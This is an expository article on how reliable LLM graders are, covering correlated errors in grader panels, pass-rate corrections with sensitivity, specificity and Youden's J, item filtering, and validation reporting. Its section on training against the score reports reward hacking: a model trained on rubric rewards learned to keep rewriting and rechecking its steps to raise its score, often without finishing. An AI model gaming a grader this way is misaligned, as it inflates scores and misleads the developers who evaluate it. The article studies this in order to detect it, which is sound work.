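If three graders are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on about 90%. If all three are wrong on the same items, the vote is still right on only 80%, so the two extra graders raise the cost without improving accuracy. Their unanimous verdicts also seem more reliable than they are.

In the best-known case for panels, Verga and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with people was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of models also had a higher Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's (0.78 against 0.67), and the panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. But much of this advantage came from GPT-4's poor performance. Haiku alone reached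 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 on the factual questions, so the panel was hardly better than its best member.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For each pair of sentences, the reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. If *k* graders have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, then:

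effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar graders would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391 = 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those. If their errors were independent, nine such graders would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

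The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of weighting the votes barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to do it. A panel is still a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad grader, because a developer without human labels doesn't know in advance which is best, and the worst of the nine was right only 64.4% of the time. None of these were checklist tasks, and graders' errors may overlap less on those.

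Panels are most useful against faults that only one grader has. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five graders score a model that coaches dental hygiene students. One grader reported made-up content in answers where no other grader did. That is a good reason to investigate that grader, although only an expert could say whether it was wrong. How the developer combines the scores also matters. If two graders give marks of 7 and 8 but a third malfunctions and gives 1, the average is 5.3 and the median is 7. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that one badly failing grader can distort a plain average without limit and proposes a more robust way to combine scores.

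Neither taking the median of several graders' verdicts nor passing uncertain cases to another grader corrects errors that the graders share. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the median never clearly beat the best single grader. They also passed only Jev's uncertain cases to a language model. This often halved the cost but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when they used the correct verdicts to choose the cut-off. The method left Jev's confident verdicts unchanged, and the language models would have repeated most of the wrong ones anyway.

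### Correcting the pass rate

Human labels can correct what more graders can't. A developer has people judge a sample of the items that the grader has judged, then calculates how often the grader recognises a true pass (its sensitivity) and a true fail (its specificity). The correction is:

corrected rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader correctly passes 95% of the items that should pass and correctly fails 80% of those that should fail, and its overall pass rate is 70%. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 67%. If 667 of 1,000 items should pass, the grader passes about 633 of them and about 67 of the other 333, which gives the observed 700.

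*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the grader's verdicts and the human sample. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses this variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the reported rate from *n* items, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q*₁ is the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The human sample contains *m*₁ passes and *m*₀ fails.

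With 1,000 graded items and 200 random human labels (about 133 passes and 67 fails), the corrected 95% interval for the example runs from about 60% to 73%. An interval based only on the grader's verdicts would run from 67% to 73%, which is far too narrow. Grading a million items would narrow the corrected interval only to about 61% to 72%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

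The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of nearly the same width. The paper's formula implies that a grader equally accurate on passes and fails must be right at least 85% of the time before correcting its verdicts can beat using only the human labels, even with unlimited grading. None of seven graders met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. Labelling one sample and reusing it for every new model would save more.

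### One correction for every model?

Reusing the sample assumes that the grader has the same error rates on every model's answers. If it catches only 70% of a second model's fails and again reports a 70% pass rate, that model's corrected rate is 62% rather than 67%. A pooled correction would give both models the same score.

Pooling can also leave the two models in the wrong order. Suppose the second model's reported rate is 72%. Correcting it with that model's own specificity gives 65%, which puts the first model about two points ahead. Pooling the two specificities into one figure of 75% gives 64% for the first model and 67% for the second. A pooled correction applies the same increasing formula to every reported rate, so it always keeps the order of the raw scores and can make a wrong order look more credible.

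Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case using multiple-choice biology questions, where the correct answers are known. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders produced these estimates of Gemma's lead, in points, with 95% intervals for the separate corrections:

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
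|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Pooled correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The pooled correction made a wrong result much worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On Gemma's answers, *J* was only 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies every error. On Qwen's answers, *J* was 0.38 for Mistral Large and 0.53 for Gemma 4.

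PPI++ starts from the human-labelled pass rate and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's pass rates on the full test and on the labelled sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Here PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead about threefold. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the pooled correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen, although the difference in *J* between the models could have been due to chance. Pooling can therefore mislead even when *J* values are similar.

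Many checklist graders should be easier to correct than these. For example, the error rates estimated earlier for GPT-4o on MultiChallenge give a *J* of about 0.83. But the correction also needs enough human-labelled examples of both passes and fails. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three human-labelled fails, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. A specificity estimated from three cases can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. When fails are rare, a developer has to label more answers until the sample contains enough fails.

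### Dropping items and adjusting marks

Correcting the overall pass rate doesn't repair individual items. In CalibratedRubric, Chen and colleagues drop the items that graders can't apply consistently. They estimate each item's measurability from *t* answers, on *a* of which all graders agree:

measurability = (1 + *a*) ÷ (2 + *t*)

With a cut-off of 0.80, an item is kept if the graders agree on nine of ten answers (a score of 0.83) and removed if they agree on eight (0.75). Requiring complete agreement would discard too many good items. If three graders each made random errors 4.5% of the time, about three-quarters of good items would fail over ten answers.

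Filtering out checklist items on which graders disagree requires at least three graders but no human labels. On legal tasks, it raised the kappa between the graders' majority verdict and human labels from 0.60 to 0.74. But the kappa describes only the items that remain, and on two sets of financial tasks fewer than half did. The filter also keeps any item on which all the graders make the same mistake, because their agreement makes it look perfectly measurable. On the legal tasks, an item's measurability correlated at only 0.13 with how well its grades matched human ones. Similarly, Han and Kim found that rewording items without human labels made graders agree more with each other but not with people.

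Other methods use human labels to adjust the marks. LLM-Rubric, which Hashemi and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns to convert the probabilities a grader assigns to each possible answer into the marks that individual human raters would give. It can therefore learn to correct a strict grader, such as one that typically gives 3 where a rater gives 4. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a much simpler version, shifting each criterion's marks by an amount estimated from the other texts. Before the shift, graders fell furthest below human accuracy on the criteria they marked most harshly, but this link disappeared afterwards.

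Adding a constant to every score can't correct a grader that ranks the wrong answer higher, and no adjustment can recover a requirement missing from the checklist. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which also fits a grader's outputs to human preferences, notes that the adjustment may fail for groups absent from the labelled data and that it inherits any faults in the human labels.

### Training against the score

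A model trained against a checklist learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly passes, so its score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. A missing item has a similar effect, because the score doesn't drop when the model neglects something the list leaves out.

Rubrics as Rewards, an existing training method, gives each solution a single checklist score, which a model can raise by visibly checking its work. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained this way on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In 48.1% of its solutions, the model kept rewriting and rechecking its steps, often without finishing.

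Xie and colleagues' alternative ties each checklist item to the step it concerns. It also calculates the reward for a correct final answer separately, so the checklist can add only a limited amount. Looping fell but still affected 26.5% of solutions, and the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

A developer can check for undeserved rewards by grading some answers with a model that isn't used in the training. Since grading models share many errors, people should also read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, where undeserved rewards are most likely.

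### What a validation report should state

Fiedler gives a list of what to report when a language model does the grading, and Nagl proposes safeguards for legal exams. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a validation report for a checklist grader should include:

- the grader's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether it judged items one at a time or together, since other items in the same call can change a verdict
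- who the human raters were, how the developer chose the answers they judged, and whether they saw the grader's verdicts first
- how often the human raters agreed with each other, which Nagl finds that legal studies rarely report
- the number of passes and fails on which grader and people agreed and disagreed, overall and for the most important items
- sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model under comparison, with intervals
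- raw and corrected scores, the correction method, the number of human labels, and whether the models shared them
- what the intervals cover, such as the choice of prompts, the human sample or repeated runs of the grader
- how the grader treated deliberately difficult answers, including evasive ones, padded ones and correct ones that the checklist's author hadn't foreseen

If *J* is low or differs greatly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.
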